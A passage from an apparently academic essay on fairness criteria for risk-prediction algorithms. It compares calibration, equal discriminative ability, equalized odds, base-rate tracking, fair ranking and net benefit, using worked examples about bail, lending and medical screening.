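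Loi and colleagues argue that predictive justice cannot explain this difference, since both systems operate in the same unjust society. The forecasts might instead seem worse because they are less accurate, since heavy policing of minority neighbourhoods distorts the crime data. But Loi and colleagues think the forecasts would still seem worse if the police demanded stronger evidence before acting on them, so that both systems had the same false positive rates.

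Loi and colleagues propose testing instead whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the injustice. Camera footage passes, because a recording of a crime would be evidence of that crime in any society. Historical crime data mostly fail, because without segregation and disinvestment, past crime would be a poor guide to where future crime will happen. Exceptions include data on busy stations, where crowds would attract pickpockets even in a just society. When evidence fails the test, they recommend more caution about using it to punish people or restrict their liberty.

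They also describe two tools for predicting reoffending. One uses facts like income and zip code, and the other uses signs of an impulsive temperament, such as heart rate and levels of the stress hormone cortisol. Many people would find the first more troubling. If both tools had the same calibration and AUROC in every group, they would be equally fair under the standard proposed by Petersen and colleagues.

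A defender of the standard can accept this limit. The test is about what people may do with evidence, so it does not show that the score itself is unfair. It is also hard to apply to a model with many inputs, because someone has to guess what each input would predict in a society that has never existed. Age would probably still predict reoffending and zip code might not, but the answer is far from obvious for an input like employment history.

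### Levelling down

Petersen and colleagues want predictions to have similar epistemic value across groups, but a developer could achieve this by making predictions worse for the group that has the better ones. In Hedden's example, somebody could hide the labels of a random four-fifths of the people in room A and give each of them the room's average score of 0.5. The scores would still be calibrated, and room A's AUROC would fall to about 0.61, nearly the same as room B's. The predictor would then roughly meet both requirements, although predictions for room B would be no better than before.

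Philosophers call this levelling down, and many regard it as a serious objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that levelling down is common in work on algorithmic fairness. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. They give no figures, but such a system might identify 80 of every 100 white patients who will develop cancer and only 60 of every 100 such Black patients.

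The developers first reclassify some Black patients from low to high risk, beginning with the least certain cases. The system now identifies 70 of every 100 future cancers among Black patients, but it also raises more false alarms. Suppose that reclassifying any more Black patients would raise too many. The developers can still close the gap by reclassifying some white patients from high to low risk, until the system identifies only 70 of every 100 future cancers among them too. Of every 100 white patients who will develop cancer, ten more then miss out on monitoring, and no Black patient benefits.

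Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that both narrowed gaps partly by lowering the figures for the better-off group. This happens because the software selects the most accurate model that makes the groups equal, and changing predictions for uncertain cases in both groups usually reduces accuracy less than raising the worse-off group to the better-off group's level. Researchers often report only the size of the gap, so readers cannot tell whether anyone gained.

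The definition Petersen and colleagues give implies that hiding labels in room A would make an unfair predictor fair. They do not recommend anything like this. They prefer collecting better data to adjusting the algorithm, and they advise reporting results for each group separately, which would make levelling down easy to spot.

Defenders of the standard could reply that fairness is only one of several things that matter. On this view, the predictor with hidden labels would be fairer but worse overall, and nobody should use it. Most egalitarians hold a view like this. But it still implies that hiding the labels is an improvement in one respect, and critics ask how it can be an improvement if it benefits nobody.

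For some goods, reducing inequality may do good even if nobody ends up with more. Large inequalities of wealth or status, for example, can make some people servile and others arrogant. Taking something away from everyone can also send a message, for better or worse. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, which treated everyone alike and insulted its Black residents. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the state's ban on same-sex marriage was in dispute, and gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly withhold a model that performs unequally across groups to force improvements. In all these cases, equal treatment matters only because of its effects.

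Competition is another exception, because making predictions worse for one group can help another when they compete for the same places. If there are 12 prizes for the highest scores, hiding most of room A's labels moves about ten of the prizes to room B. People in room B gain, although fewer prizes go to people whose coins land heads (seven or eight instead of nine). Cancer screening does not usually involve such competition, because finding one patient's cancer does not prevent doctors from finding another's.

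Some egalitarians would say that predictive quality is the wrong thing to equalise. Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who sees equality as people being able to live together as equals. Zhang argues that equal accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Zhang thinks pretrial tools should give Black defendants lower risk scores because pretrial detention does more damage to Black communities. The scores would then be less accurate estimates of risk. A court could get the same result by keeping the scores and setting a higher threshold for detaining Black defendants, so Zhang's argument is stronger as a claim about decisions than about scores.

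### Equality and its alternatives

Suppose a hospital has to choose between two well-calibrated models for two groups of the same size. Model X has an AUROC of 0.82 for group A and 0.70 for group B. Model Y has an AUROC of 0.72 for both. The table shows what four standards imply if we treat AUROC as a measure of how much a model benefits a group.

| Standard | What it requires | Choice |
|---|---|---|
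| Equality | Similar performance in every group | Y |
| Priority | The greatest total benefit, with extra weight for the worse-served group | X, unless gains for group B count more than five times as much as losses for group A |
| Minimax | The best possible performance for the worst-served group | Y |
| Minimum standard | Performance above a fixed level in every group | Either model if the level is 0.70, only Y if it is 0.72, neither if it is 0.75 |

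If Model Y had an AUROC of 0.69 for both groups, it would be worse than Model X for everyone. Model Y would still be preferable under equality, but not under priority or minimax, and it would fail a minimum standard of 0.70.

A minimax model minimises the maximum error across groups. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) shows that under this standard every group does at least as well as it would if all groups had the same error. If all groups have the same error, that error is also the maximum, and a minimax model's maximum error can't be higher. One can therefore find the best model with equal errors by finding a minimax model and then deliberately making it worse for the groups with lower error.

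Minimax still permits some levelling down. In Hedden's example, nobody can reduce room B's Brier score below 0.24. Hiding four in five of the labels in room A would raise its Brier score from 0.156 to about 0.23, which is still lower than room B's. The highest error would not change, so the damaged predictor would be just as good by the minimax standard. To avoid this, *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) proposes that, among the models that are best for the worst-served group, developers choose the one that is best for the second-worst, and so on. In Hedden's example, this means leaving the labels visible.

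Minimax also takes no account of how many people gain or lose. In the earlier example of a symptom that means different risks for different groups, suppose everyone were given a score of 20% instead of 28%. The error would fall from 18 percentage points to 10 for the minority, who are a tenth of the patients, and rise from 2 to 10 for the majority. Under minimax this is an improvement, although nine patients lose eight points of accuracy for every one who gains eight. On the priority view, the change is worthwhile only if a gain for a minority patient counts more than nine times as much as an equal loss for a majority patient. The priority view seems closer to how people weigh such cases, but it requires someone to choose how much extra weight the minority's gains receive.

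The conflict disappears if the model can treat each group separately. Minimising the total error then also minimises the error in each group, so minimax is no reason to change the model. *OxonFair* (2024), a paper about a fairness toolkit, also describes cases where minimax methods and ordinary training give indistinguishable results. The standards conflict mainly when the groups have to share a model or a limited budget for collecting data.

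Mittelstadt and colleagues favour minimum standards, or "minimum rate constraints". For example, developers would have to ensure that a screening system finds at least a certain share of future cancers in every group. In a test on census data, they required a model to give a positive prediction to at least a certain share of each sex. As they raised the minimum, the rate for women rose until it matched the rate for men, and then both rose together. The rate for men never fell, whereas it had fallen when they enforced equality. However, the model was usually less accurate than a standard method that achieved the same degree of equality.

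A minimum standard gives a sensible result in Hedden's example too. If the minimum AUROC is 0.70, no predictor is good enough for room B. The labels there are not informative enough for the purpose, but this does not mean that copying them is unfair. An AUROC of 0.60 may be adequate for deciding who gets a letter about a health check, but not for deciding who goes to jail. The minimum therefore depends on how people will use the scores, which is information Petersen and colleagues hoped not to need.

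## Equal error rates as a rival standard

ProPublica's objection to COMPAS assumes that people with the same outcome should face the same chance of misclassification, whatever their group. If Ŷ = 1 means that somebody classed a person as high risk, the standard requires, for any two groups a and b,

P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, G=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, G=b) and

P(Ŷ=0 | Y=1, G=a) = P(Ŷ=0 | Y=1, G=b).

Computer scientists call equal error rates across groups "equalized odds" or "error rate balance". This standard applies to classifications, and separation is the corresponding condition for scores. Hedden explains in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that the standard rests on the idea that people who behave the same way should, on balance, get the same treatment. Hedden rejects the standard, but Hu names Deborah Hellman and David Gray Grant as philosophers who have tried to rehabilitate criteria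 of this kind.

### Hellman's defence

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman argues that fairness requires striking the same balance between errors for every group in the same setting. Most people would call it unequal treatment if juries convicted white defendants only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but convicted Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not. Hellman argues that such a rule can also be expressed as a balance between convicting innocent people and acquitting guilty ones. The balance can differ between settings. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. Airport security accepts the opposite balance, because a needless search does little harm and a missed terrorist can kill.

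Hellman compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. For COMPAS, the ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants (45% to 28%) and 0.5 for white defendants (23% to 48%). Equal ratios are easier to achieve than equal error rates. A tool with false positive and false negative rates of 10% and 20% in one group and 20% and 40% in another has the same ratio in both, although both rates are twice as high in the second group.

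Hellman treats unequal error ratios as a sign of possible unfairness, not as unfair in themselves. They give people a reason to spend more on checking the data, especially when the outcome is an arrest and the police may have treated the groups differently. They may also show that a tool is compounding an earlier injustice. For example, if people abused as children are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that counts the abuse against them may predict accurately, but it makes them suffer again for what somebody else did to them.

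Hellman also doubts that fairness requires equally informative scores. If an exam measures women's knowledge better than men's, a well-prepared man can't distinguish himself from less prepared men who get the same grade. But if readers of the grades don't know anyone's sex, a well-prepared woman can't distinguish herself from those men either. Hellman concludes that men can complain about the lack of a better exam for everyone, but not about unfairness to men. This argument depends on the readers not knowing anyone's sex. A doctor usually knows a patient's sex, and a doctor who also knows that a score is less reliable for men will give it less weight only for men.

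### The conflict with calibration

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that a score calibrated within groups usually cannot have the same average among positives in every group and the same average among negatives in every group. The proof is short. Let m be a group's base rate, x the average score of its positives and y the average score of its negatives. Calibration makes the group's average score equal m, because a share r of the people at each score r have the outcome. The average score is also mx + (1 − m)y, so

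m = mx + (1 − m)y, which rearranges to m(1 − x) = (1 − m)y.

Suppose the average score of positives, x, and the average score of negatives, y, are the same in two groups. If x is below 1, the equation gives m/(1 − m) = y/(1 − x), which only one base rate m can satisfy. If the groups have different base rates, x must therefore be 1 and y must be 0, so the predictor must be perfect, scoring every positive 1 and every negative 0. Separation would also make these averages equal across the groups, so when base rates differ, it too requires a perfect predictor.

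Chouldechova derived a similar conflict for classifications. Let PPV be the positive predictive value, the share of people classed as high risk who have the outcome. The true positives make up a share m(1 − FNR) of the group, where FNR is the false negative rate, and there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive. Dividing by the share of negatives, 1 − m, gives the false positive rate:

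FPR = [m/(1 − m)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless there are no false positives. In both groups in the table, 75% of high-risk labels are correct, and the classification misses 40% of the positives.

| | Group with base rate 50% | Group with base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
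| People | 100 | 100 |
| Positives classed as high risk | 30 of 50 | 12 of 20 |
| Negatives classed as high risk | 10 of 50 | 4 of 80 |
| PPV | 75% | 75% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

### How risks are spread around the threshold

Error rates depend on how many people in a group have risks far from the threshold, as well as on how the decision maker treats people close to it. Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. In the earlier example with base rates of two thirds and one third, every score is the person's true risk. If a judge detains everyone with a risk above 50%, the false positive rate is 50% in group A and 12.5% in group B, while the false negative rate is 12.5% in group A and 50% in group B. This resembles the COMPAS pattern, although the scores are as good as the information allows and the judge applies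 one rule to everybody. High risks are more common in group A, so a larger share of its members who do not reoffend had a risk above 50%.

A group's error rate can change even when no one is treated differently. If 20 of a group's 60 negatives are classed as high risk, the false positive rate is 33%. If the police then arrest 60 more people who pose almost no risk, and the tool correctly labels them low risk, the rate falls to 17%, but the original 20 are no better off. Hellman accepts this point, noting that the ratio of errors among random arrestees would differ from the ratio among people arrested on strong evidence, and therefore treats unequal ratios only as a warning.

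Equalising both error rates in the two-group example requires a threshold of about 0.65 for group A and 0.35 for group B. All four error rates are then 28%. But the judge now releases a member of group A with a 60% risk and detains a member of group B with a 40% risk. The share of people the judge misclassifies rises from 25% to 28% in each group.

### Calibrated scores with equal error rates

The proof about averages applies only to scores, and Chouldechova's identity concerns the PPV, which can differ between groups even when the scores are calibrated. Neither result rules out equal error rates in decisions based on calibrated scores. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) asked whether a designer could supply calibrated scores that would lead a rational decision maker to equal error rates, without the decision maker considering anyone's group.

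A simple version of the idea works in the two-group example. The designer splits group A at a true risk of 0.65 and group B at 0.35, then replaces each person's score with the outcome rate among members of their group on the same side of the split.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| New score for the higher-risk part | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| New score for the lower-risk part | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| False positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 | 28% | 28% |
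| False negative rate at a threshold of 0.5 | 28% | 28% |

The new scores are calibrated within each group. A judge who detains everyone with a score above 0.5 can believe every score, ignore group membership and still produce equal error rates for the two groups.

Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that this has drawbacks. The predictive values must differ, so a high-risk label is right 84% of the time in group A and 56% of the time in group B. The decisions also generally differ from the best ones given all the information, which the designer in the example hides from the judge. A person in group B with a true risk of 40% now scores 0.56, while a person in group A with a true risk of 60% scores 0.44. The result also depends on the judge's threshold, since a judge who used 0.6 would detain nobody from group B.

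Petersen and colleagues cite this construction to correct the belief that calibration within groups always rules out equal error rates, and they add that calibration and equal discriminative ability are fully compatible. They are right on both points, but the construction also exposes a weakness in their standard. Replacing the true risks with the new scores lowers the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.72 in both groups. The new scores still satisfy both requirements exactly, because they are calibrated and the AUROCs are equal. The definition of a fair model therefore gives no reason to prefer the true risks to scores that rank some lower-risk people above higher-risk ones.

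The construction also shows that when a decision maker applies one threshold to calibrated scores, the group with the higher base rate need not have the higher false positive rate. Long relies on the claim that it must, but this is only a common pattern. Equal error rates therefore do not always require openly different thresholds, although here the designer has in effect built different thresholds into the scores.

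### Long's case against equal false positive rates

Long argues that a difference in false positive rates gives nobody grounds to complain of unfairness. In his example, a teacher grades two sections of 30 students, and every paper deserves either an A or a B. Twenty papers in Section 1 and ten in Section 2 deserve an A. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1 and 20 in Section 2, and 80% of the Bs in each section are correct. The false positive rate, which is the share of papers deserving an A that get a B, is therefore 2 in 20 in Section 1 and 4 in 10 in Section 2.

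Filbert, one of those four, complains that students like him were four times as likely to get the wrong grade in his section as in Section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because a B has a 20% chance of being wrong in either section. Long thinks that members of a group have no complaint about unfairness between the groups if they have no reason to prefer being in the other group.

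This reply does not settle Filbert's complaint, which is about the chance that a paper deserving an A gets a B. The 20% is the chance that a B is wrong. If the A papers were equally good in both sections, a teacher who graded them in the same way would misjudge about the same share in each. The gap must therefore come from harsher grading in Section 2, A papers there that were closer to the borderline, or bad luck. Filbert has a good complaint if the teacher was harsher. Long's argument works only if the difference lies in the papers, and the equal accuracy of the Bs does not establish that.

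Long argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves, because a standard that requires equalising them can recommend bad policies. Suppose a court uses COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants have a higher base rate, so equalising the false positive rates would mean setting a higher threshold for them. Some would get nothing while equally risky white defendants were paid. If unequal false positive rates were unfair in themselves, fairness would give the court some reason to do this, and Long thinks it gives none. The same standard happens to help the disadvantaged group when the scores are used for bail decisions.

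Long also explains that equal false positive rates seem attractive because they resemble the equal chances of a fair lottery. Suppose the organisers of a caving trip know that 50 men and 100 women are short enough to go, but have room for only 120. A lottery should give each of the 150 the same one-in-five chance of exclusion. A judge cannot hold such a lottery among people who would not reoffend, because the judge does not know who they are.

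Long allows that false positive rates can matter indirectly. A community may suffer more from each needless detention when many of its members are already in jail. That additional harm, rather than the unequal rates themselves, would justify a higher threshold for detaining its members.

### Counting errors differently

A defender can revise the standard by changing what counts as an error. Under the revision, a judge wrongly detains a defendant if the defendant's chance of reoffending was too low to justify detention, whether or not the defendant later reoffends. This removes the problem of infra-marginality. In the two-group example, where each score is the person's actual chance, the judge with a single threshold makes no errors, and neither does the predictor in Hedden's coin example.

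The remaining errors come from misleading evidence. A defendant who is unlikely to reoffend may still have an unstable job and live in a heavily policed area, so a tool may score them as high risk. Marginalised groups probably contain more such people, so the revised standard identifies something that seems unfair. It can still conflict with calibration, for instance when race is evidence of risk that no other available fact captures. It is also very hard to audit, because nobody observes a person's chance of reoffending. And it assumes that each person has one such chance, but the true risk a model estimates depends on the information it receives.

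Another proposal comes from the law of criminal evidence. Di Bello and O'Neil argued in 2020 that everyone should face an equal risk of mistaken conviction, a principle they call equal protection. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) finds that this principle avoids many of the counterexamples to equal error rates but gives the wrong result in some common situations. For example, it can fail when group membership affects the predictor, as when a bank predicts default from income and race affects income. The paper proposes judging how a procedure allocates the risk of error by looking at the causes of that risk.

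Better predictions can also reduce gaps in error rates between groups without using different thresholds. Purves and Davis describe a study by Skeem and Lowenkamp in which giving a risk tool access to race reduced the imbalance in error rates while largely preserving the tool's predictive value. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) considers lenders who are uncertain which applicants will repay. It proves that, to remove the unequal effects of this uncertainty, either the group with the lower average repayment rate must be over-represented among approved applicants, or lenders must predict more accurately for that group than for others. It recommends collecting extra data about disadvantaged applicants.

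That recommendation conflicts with equal epistemic value. A lender who deliberately predicted better for disadvantaged applicants would probably violate the requirement of similar discriminative ability, even if nobody received worse predictions than before. Lazar and Stone's theory of predictive justice does not rule this out, because it gives priority to disadvantaged groups.

### Base-rate tracking

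Benjamin Eva, whose example of drivers' accident risk appeared earlier, proposed a different rival in 2022. Base-rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates:

E[R | G=a] − E[R | G=b] = m_a − m_b.

Eva's reason, which Hu quotes, is that an algorithm should treat two groups differently only to the extent that the groups differ. For example, it would be unfair to score white loan applicants as much safer than Black applicants if the two groups defaulted at nearly the same rate.

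A score calibrated within groups always meets this condition, because each group's average score then equals its base rate. A score can also meet the condition without being calibrated. In Eva's example, young and old drivers both have an average score of 6/80 and a base rate of 3/80, so the groups don't differ on either measure, although both groups' scores are too high on average. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that the condition is strictly weaker than calibration.

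They also prove that it still conflicts with equalized odds except in trivial cases. For scores, this follows from the earlier algebra. If positives average x and negatives average y in both groups, the groups' average scores differ by (m_a − m_b)(x − y). When base rates differ, this equals the gap in base rates, m_a − m_b, only if x − y = 1, which again means a perfect predictor. For example, if positives average 0.7 and negatives 0.3 in both groups, a gap of 30 percentage points in base rates shrinks to 12 points in average scores. The conflict therefore arises even without requiring every individual score to be accurate.

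Unlike Petersen and colleagues' standard, base-rate tracking rules out average errors of the same size in opposite directions for two groups. But a model can track base rates and still rank the people within a group in the wrong order. The lender that used only zip codes also satisfies base-rate tracking, because its scores were calibrated.

Hu objects that Eva's reason is ambiguous. It may mean that a lender should not give a white applicant and a Black applicant different scores when their risks are similar. But racial base rates indicate those two people's risks only if race is the right way to group each of them, an assumption Hu rejected in the case of Emily's score. Eva's reason may instead be only about group averages, which Hu thinks matter much less morally because a lender makes decisions about individual applicants.

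Hu also questions whether Eva's model treats young drivers fairly, since it separates them by credit rating for no good reason. Petersen and colleagues' second requirement can detect this, because the model's AUROC is 0.50 for young drivers and about 0.59 for old drivers.

### Attempts at reconciliation

One way to reconcile the criteria is to weaken calibration further. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a condition called Spanning, which every calibrated score satisfies and which is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases. But a score can satisfy Spanning without being calibrated, so anyone who values calibration because it lets a doctor or judge believe the score would have to check for calibration separately.

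Others keep the criteria and look for a principle that determines when each applies. Hu mentions Fabian Beigang and Sune Holm, one of Petersen's co-authors, among those who have tried to reconcile them. Holm draws on John Broome's theory that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If a defendant's claim to release depends on whether they would in fact reoffend, the theory seems to favour equal error rates. If it depends on the evidence available to the judge, defendants with the same true risk have equal claims, and a single threshold seems fairer. Clinton Castro and Michele Loi reply that equal rates between groups do not give individuals equal chances, since two people in the same group who would not reoffend may still face very different chances of detention.

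*Fair equality of chances* expresses equal error rates and equal predictive values in a single formula. People who are equal in whatever justifies a benefit, J, should have the same expectation of receiving the benefit, U, whatever their group. The formula requires equal error rates if J is the outcome and U is the decision, and equal predictive values if J is the decision and U is the outcome. Bail fits the first version if people who would not reoffend deserve release for that reason. A film recommendation service fits the second, since people who follow its recommendations should have the same chance of enjoying the film.

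To apply the formula, someone must still decide what justifies the benefit (J), and a risk score does not determine this. A doctor could use an estimate of heart disease risk to advise a patient, and a hospital could use the same estimate to choose which patients get a scarce treatment. J might differ between these two uses.

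## Rankings, decisions and their consequences

Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that a score meeting both of their requirements can still produce an unfair ranking. This becomes a problem when a treatment is scarce and a hospital gives it to the people with the highest scores.

### Selecting from the top of the list

For such cases they suggest a test. Each group's share of the people selected should match its share of the people who have the outcome. If Ŷ = 1 means that the hospital selects someone, then for every group g,

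P(G=g | Ŷ=1) = P(G=g | Y=1).

This should hold at every threshold in the range that matters, because nobody may know in advance how many places there will be.

The earlier example with base rates of two thirds and one third fails the test, although every score in it is the person's true risk. If the groups are the same size, two thirds of the people who will have the outcome belong to group A. At a threshold t, a share 1 − t² of group A and a share (1 − t)² of group B score high enough, so group A supplies

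(1 − t²) / [(1 − t²) + (1 − t)²] = (1 + t)/2

of those selected. That is 75% at a threshold of 0.5 and 90% at 0.8, against a target of 67%. The shares match only at a threshold of one third, and below that group A gets too few places.

Better modelling would not help. Group A can supply two people for every one from group B throughout a range of thresholds only if it has twice as many people as group B at every score in that range. But the groups have the same number of people with a true risk of 0.5, and group A has four times as many with a true risk of 0.8. A developer could pass the test only by moving scores away from the true risks, which is why Petersen and colleagues say one can optimise for accurate risks or for fair ranking, but not both.

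They measure the failure with a statistic called the expected under-representation. At each threshold, they divide a group's share of the people selected by its share of the people who have the outcome, and cap the result at 1. They then average these ratios over thresholds drawn from all the scores in the test set. Despite the name, higher values are better, and 1 means that the group is never under-represented. In the example, the statistic is 0.96 for group A and 0.67 for group B. Group B's average hides a much lower ratio of 0.3 at a threshold of 0.8.

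### Three ways to fill 40 places

Suppose each group has 100 people and the hospital has 40 places. It could take the 40 people at highest risk. It could pass the 2023 test by taking the two riskiest remaining people from group A for every one from group B. Or it could follow demographic parity, which requires selecting the same share of every group.

| | By risk alone | Two from A for each one from B | Demographic parity |
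|---|---|---|---|
| Selected from A and B | 36 and 4 | 27 and 13 | 20 and 20 |
| Lowest risk selected in A and B | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.86 and 0.63 | 0.89 and 0.55 |
| Selected people who will have the outcome | 36 | 35 | 33 |
| Share of A's positives selected | 49% | 37% | 28% |
| Share of B's positives selected | 10% | 30% | 42% |

The strongest case for the test is in the bottom rows. When the hospital chooses patients by risk alone, a person in group B who will fall ill has a one-in-ten chance of treatment, compared with almost a one-in-two chance for such a person in group A. Passing the test removes most of that gap, and the hospital treats only about one fewer person who will fall ill.

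In the second row, the hospital follows the two-to-one rule and turns away someone in group A with a risk of 80% while treating someone in group B with a risk of 65%. If a person's claim to treatment depends on how likely they are to need it, the patient from group A has reason to object to the rule.

The test also measures only how many people the hospital selects from each group, so a hospital would pass even if it gave group B's 13 places to people who would have stayed well. The test treats the outcome as yes or no, but Petersen and colleagues point out that a disease may be equally common in two groups and more severe in one, which would change which ranking is fair.

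Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* lists an equivalent of this test, which requires the number of people selected, divided by the number who have the outcome, to be the same in every group. His coin predictor violates it, because it predicts heads for 12 people in room A and 10 in room B, although 10 people in each room toss heads. Fairness therefore does not always require a predictor to match shares. Matching shares also fits poorly with equal error rates. The judge who equalised all four error rates at 28% would detain 57 people from group A and 43 from group B, well short of the two-to-one ratio that matching shares would require.

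Petersen and colleagues introduce their test only as "one example" of what a fair distribution might require, yet they conclude that ranking people directly by predicted risk is "likely to be unfair". I doubt that their argument supports that conclusion. It shows that accurate scores cannot guarantee any particular representation of groups, but someone still has to argue that a given representation is owed.

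### People the model knows little about

Groups can also receive unequal numbers of places even when the outcome is equally common in both. In the earlier blood-test example, half of each group has the disease, but the scores are 0.9 and 0.1 in group A and 0.6 and 0.4 in group B. A hospital that treats everyone above 0.7 treats half of group A and nobody in group B. If it lowers the threshold to 0.3, it treats half of group A and all of group B. Less informative scores are closer to the group's average, so fewer people pass a high threshold and more pass a low one.

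Something like this happened in the depression study, which Petersen and colleagues designed partly to see what would happen if a health service used such scores to ration care. Groups with higher AUROCs had more extreme scores, so their members were among the first to qualify. People in groups that were harder to predict would tend to miss out when places were few. The groups may also have differed in how common a diagnosis was, which would affect selection.

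Economists had described the mechanism in the labour market half a century earlier. Edmund Phelps proposed a model in 1972 in which employers cannot see how able an applicant is and have to rely on a test. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restated the model and corrected some of the conclusions people had drawn from it. If test scores equal true ability plus random error, the employer's best prediction is

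predicted ability = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × test score,

where γ, the reliability of the test, is the variance of ability divided by the variance of test scores. The less reliable the test, the more the employer relies on the group average.

Suppose ability has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in two groups, but γ is 0.8 in the first and 0.5 in the second. An applicant who scores 70 on the test has a predicted ability of 66 in the first group and 60 in the second. For applicants who score 30, the predictions are 34 and 40. An employer who hired everyone and paid them in proportion to their predicted ability would pay both groups the same on average, so Aigner and Cain denied that this was economic discrimination against either group.

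The outcome is different if the employer hires only applicants with high predicted ability. With a minimum predicted ability of 65, the employer hires 4.7% of the first group and 1.7% of the second, although 6.7% of each group have an actual ability of at least 65. Aigner and Cain describe an extreme version in which the test is perfect for white applicants and worthless for Black applicants. If employers hire only people of above-average predicted ability, they hire half the white applicants and no Black applicants. Aigner and Cain thought this model suited college admissions better than most jobs, and they doubted that theories of this kind explained much of the discrimination in the labour market.

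Aigner and Cain also considered employers who dislike uncertainty and would therefore pay less to a group of workers whose ability is harder to predict, even if that group were as able on average as other workers. But they thought the pay gap between Black and white workers was too large for this to explain. Large firms can absorb the occasional bad hire, and a large pay penalty for uncertainty would give someone a reason to develop a better test.

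These cases give a practical reason to require similar discriminative ability across groups. The 2023 argument could not rest on this reason because it left decisions out. A gap in AUROC is a warning that one group will be selected too rarely when places are scarce, although in the earlier bail example not being selected was an advantage.

### Demographic parity and its defence

American employment law has a loose version of demographic parity. Under 1978 guidelines, an employer may face liability if it hires one group at less than four fifths of the rate at which it hires another. In the two-group example, selecting everyone with a risk above 50% means selecting 75% of group A and 25% of group B, a ratio of one third.

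Most writers on prediction reject demographic parity as a general standard, because even a perfect predictor violates it when base rates differ. Its defenders reply that injustice may have caused those differences. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, set out the most plausible form of this defence and test it. They distinguish between the potential people are born with, the abilities they develop, and the measurements a decision maker sees. Groups with equal potential can end up with different measurements because unequal circumstances led them to develop different abilities or because the measurements are distorted.

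One example, about loans, comes from the computer scientist Reuben Binns. Suppose that women's records show more missed repayments than men's. The records may be distorted because lenders were more lenient with men who paid late. Or women may more often be single parents, which makes loans harder to repay. Women are not responsible for either, so it seems wrong for a lender to disadvantage them for it, and lending to the same proportion of women and men would prevent that.

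Comparing epistemic value across groups will not show whether a score passes on a disadvantage that should never have existed, because a score can do so even when it is calibrated and discriminates equally well for both sexes.

Hertweck and colleagues give an example in which a group's disadvantage is unjust, yet equalising treatment rates would be a mistake. A painful congenital disorder is more common in one group because discrimination has forced its members to live near polluting factories. A treatment before birth prevents the disorder but causes recurrent migraines. If doctors could predict perfectly which children would have the disorder, they would treat more children from the polluted neighbourhoods. Nobody could complain, since only the children who need the treatment would get it, and all of them would. Equalising the rates would mean leaving some child with the disorder untreated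 or giving migraines to some child who didn't need the treatment.

In their other example, a rescue service sends drones after a flood to where they are likely to save the most people, which is usually the crowded city. One group mostly lives in the suburbs, by choice, and its members are a tenth as likely to be rescued. No earlier injustice caused this disadvantage, yet it seems unfair to give them so little chance. Hertweck and colleagues think the service should accept saving fewer people to make the chances of rescue more equal, though they admit that this case is less clear-cut than the first.

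The two cases differ because everyone in the flood needs rescuing, whereas the treatment harms anyone who does not need it. Demographic parity makes most sense when selection benefits everyone about equally, which is not true of statins, surgery or a loan that the borrower cannot repay.

### Net benefit, group by group

Net benefit puts those costs into the calculation. Treating a person whose risk is s is worthwhile on average if s × b is greater than (1 − s) × c, where b is the benefit of treating someone who would have the outcome and c is the harm of treating someone who would not. The best threshold is therefore t = c/(b + c). A doctor who treats from a risk of 10% is in effect accepting nine needless treatments for each useful one. If TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among N people, the net benefit is

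TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t).

Neither b nor c depends on how common the outcome is in a group. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* that if a score is calibrated within groups and the costs are the same for everyone, the same threshold is best for every group. They tested the implications using models that estimate ten-year cardiovascular risk to guide statin use. They trained some models in the ordinary way, penalised others for differences between groups in error rates or AUROC, and trained others to do as well as possible for the worst-served group. The fairness methods typically gave no group more net benefit than ordinary training with a sensibly chosen threshold.

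This result is awkward for anyone who wants developers to adjust training to make discriminative ability similar across groups, although Petersen and colleagues prefer better data to such adjustments. It holds only if outcomes are recorded equally well in every group and there is enough treatment for everyone above the threshold. The second condition fails in every example about scarce places.

Net benefit also has a flaw as a way of comparing groups. If the hospital treats nobody, the net benefit is zero in every group, although the group with more illness is plainly worse off. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, correct this by putting the base rate m back in:

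subgroup net benefit = 1 − m + λ × net benefit.

Here λ is the effectiveness of the treatment, such as the proportion by which it reduces the risk of the outcome. A group in which nobody is treated gets 1 if nobody has the outcome and 0 if everybody has it.

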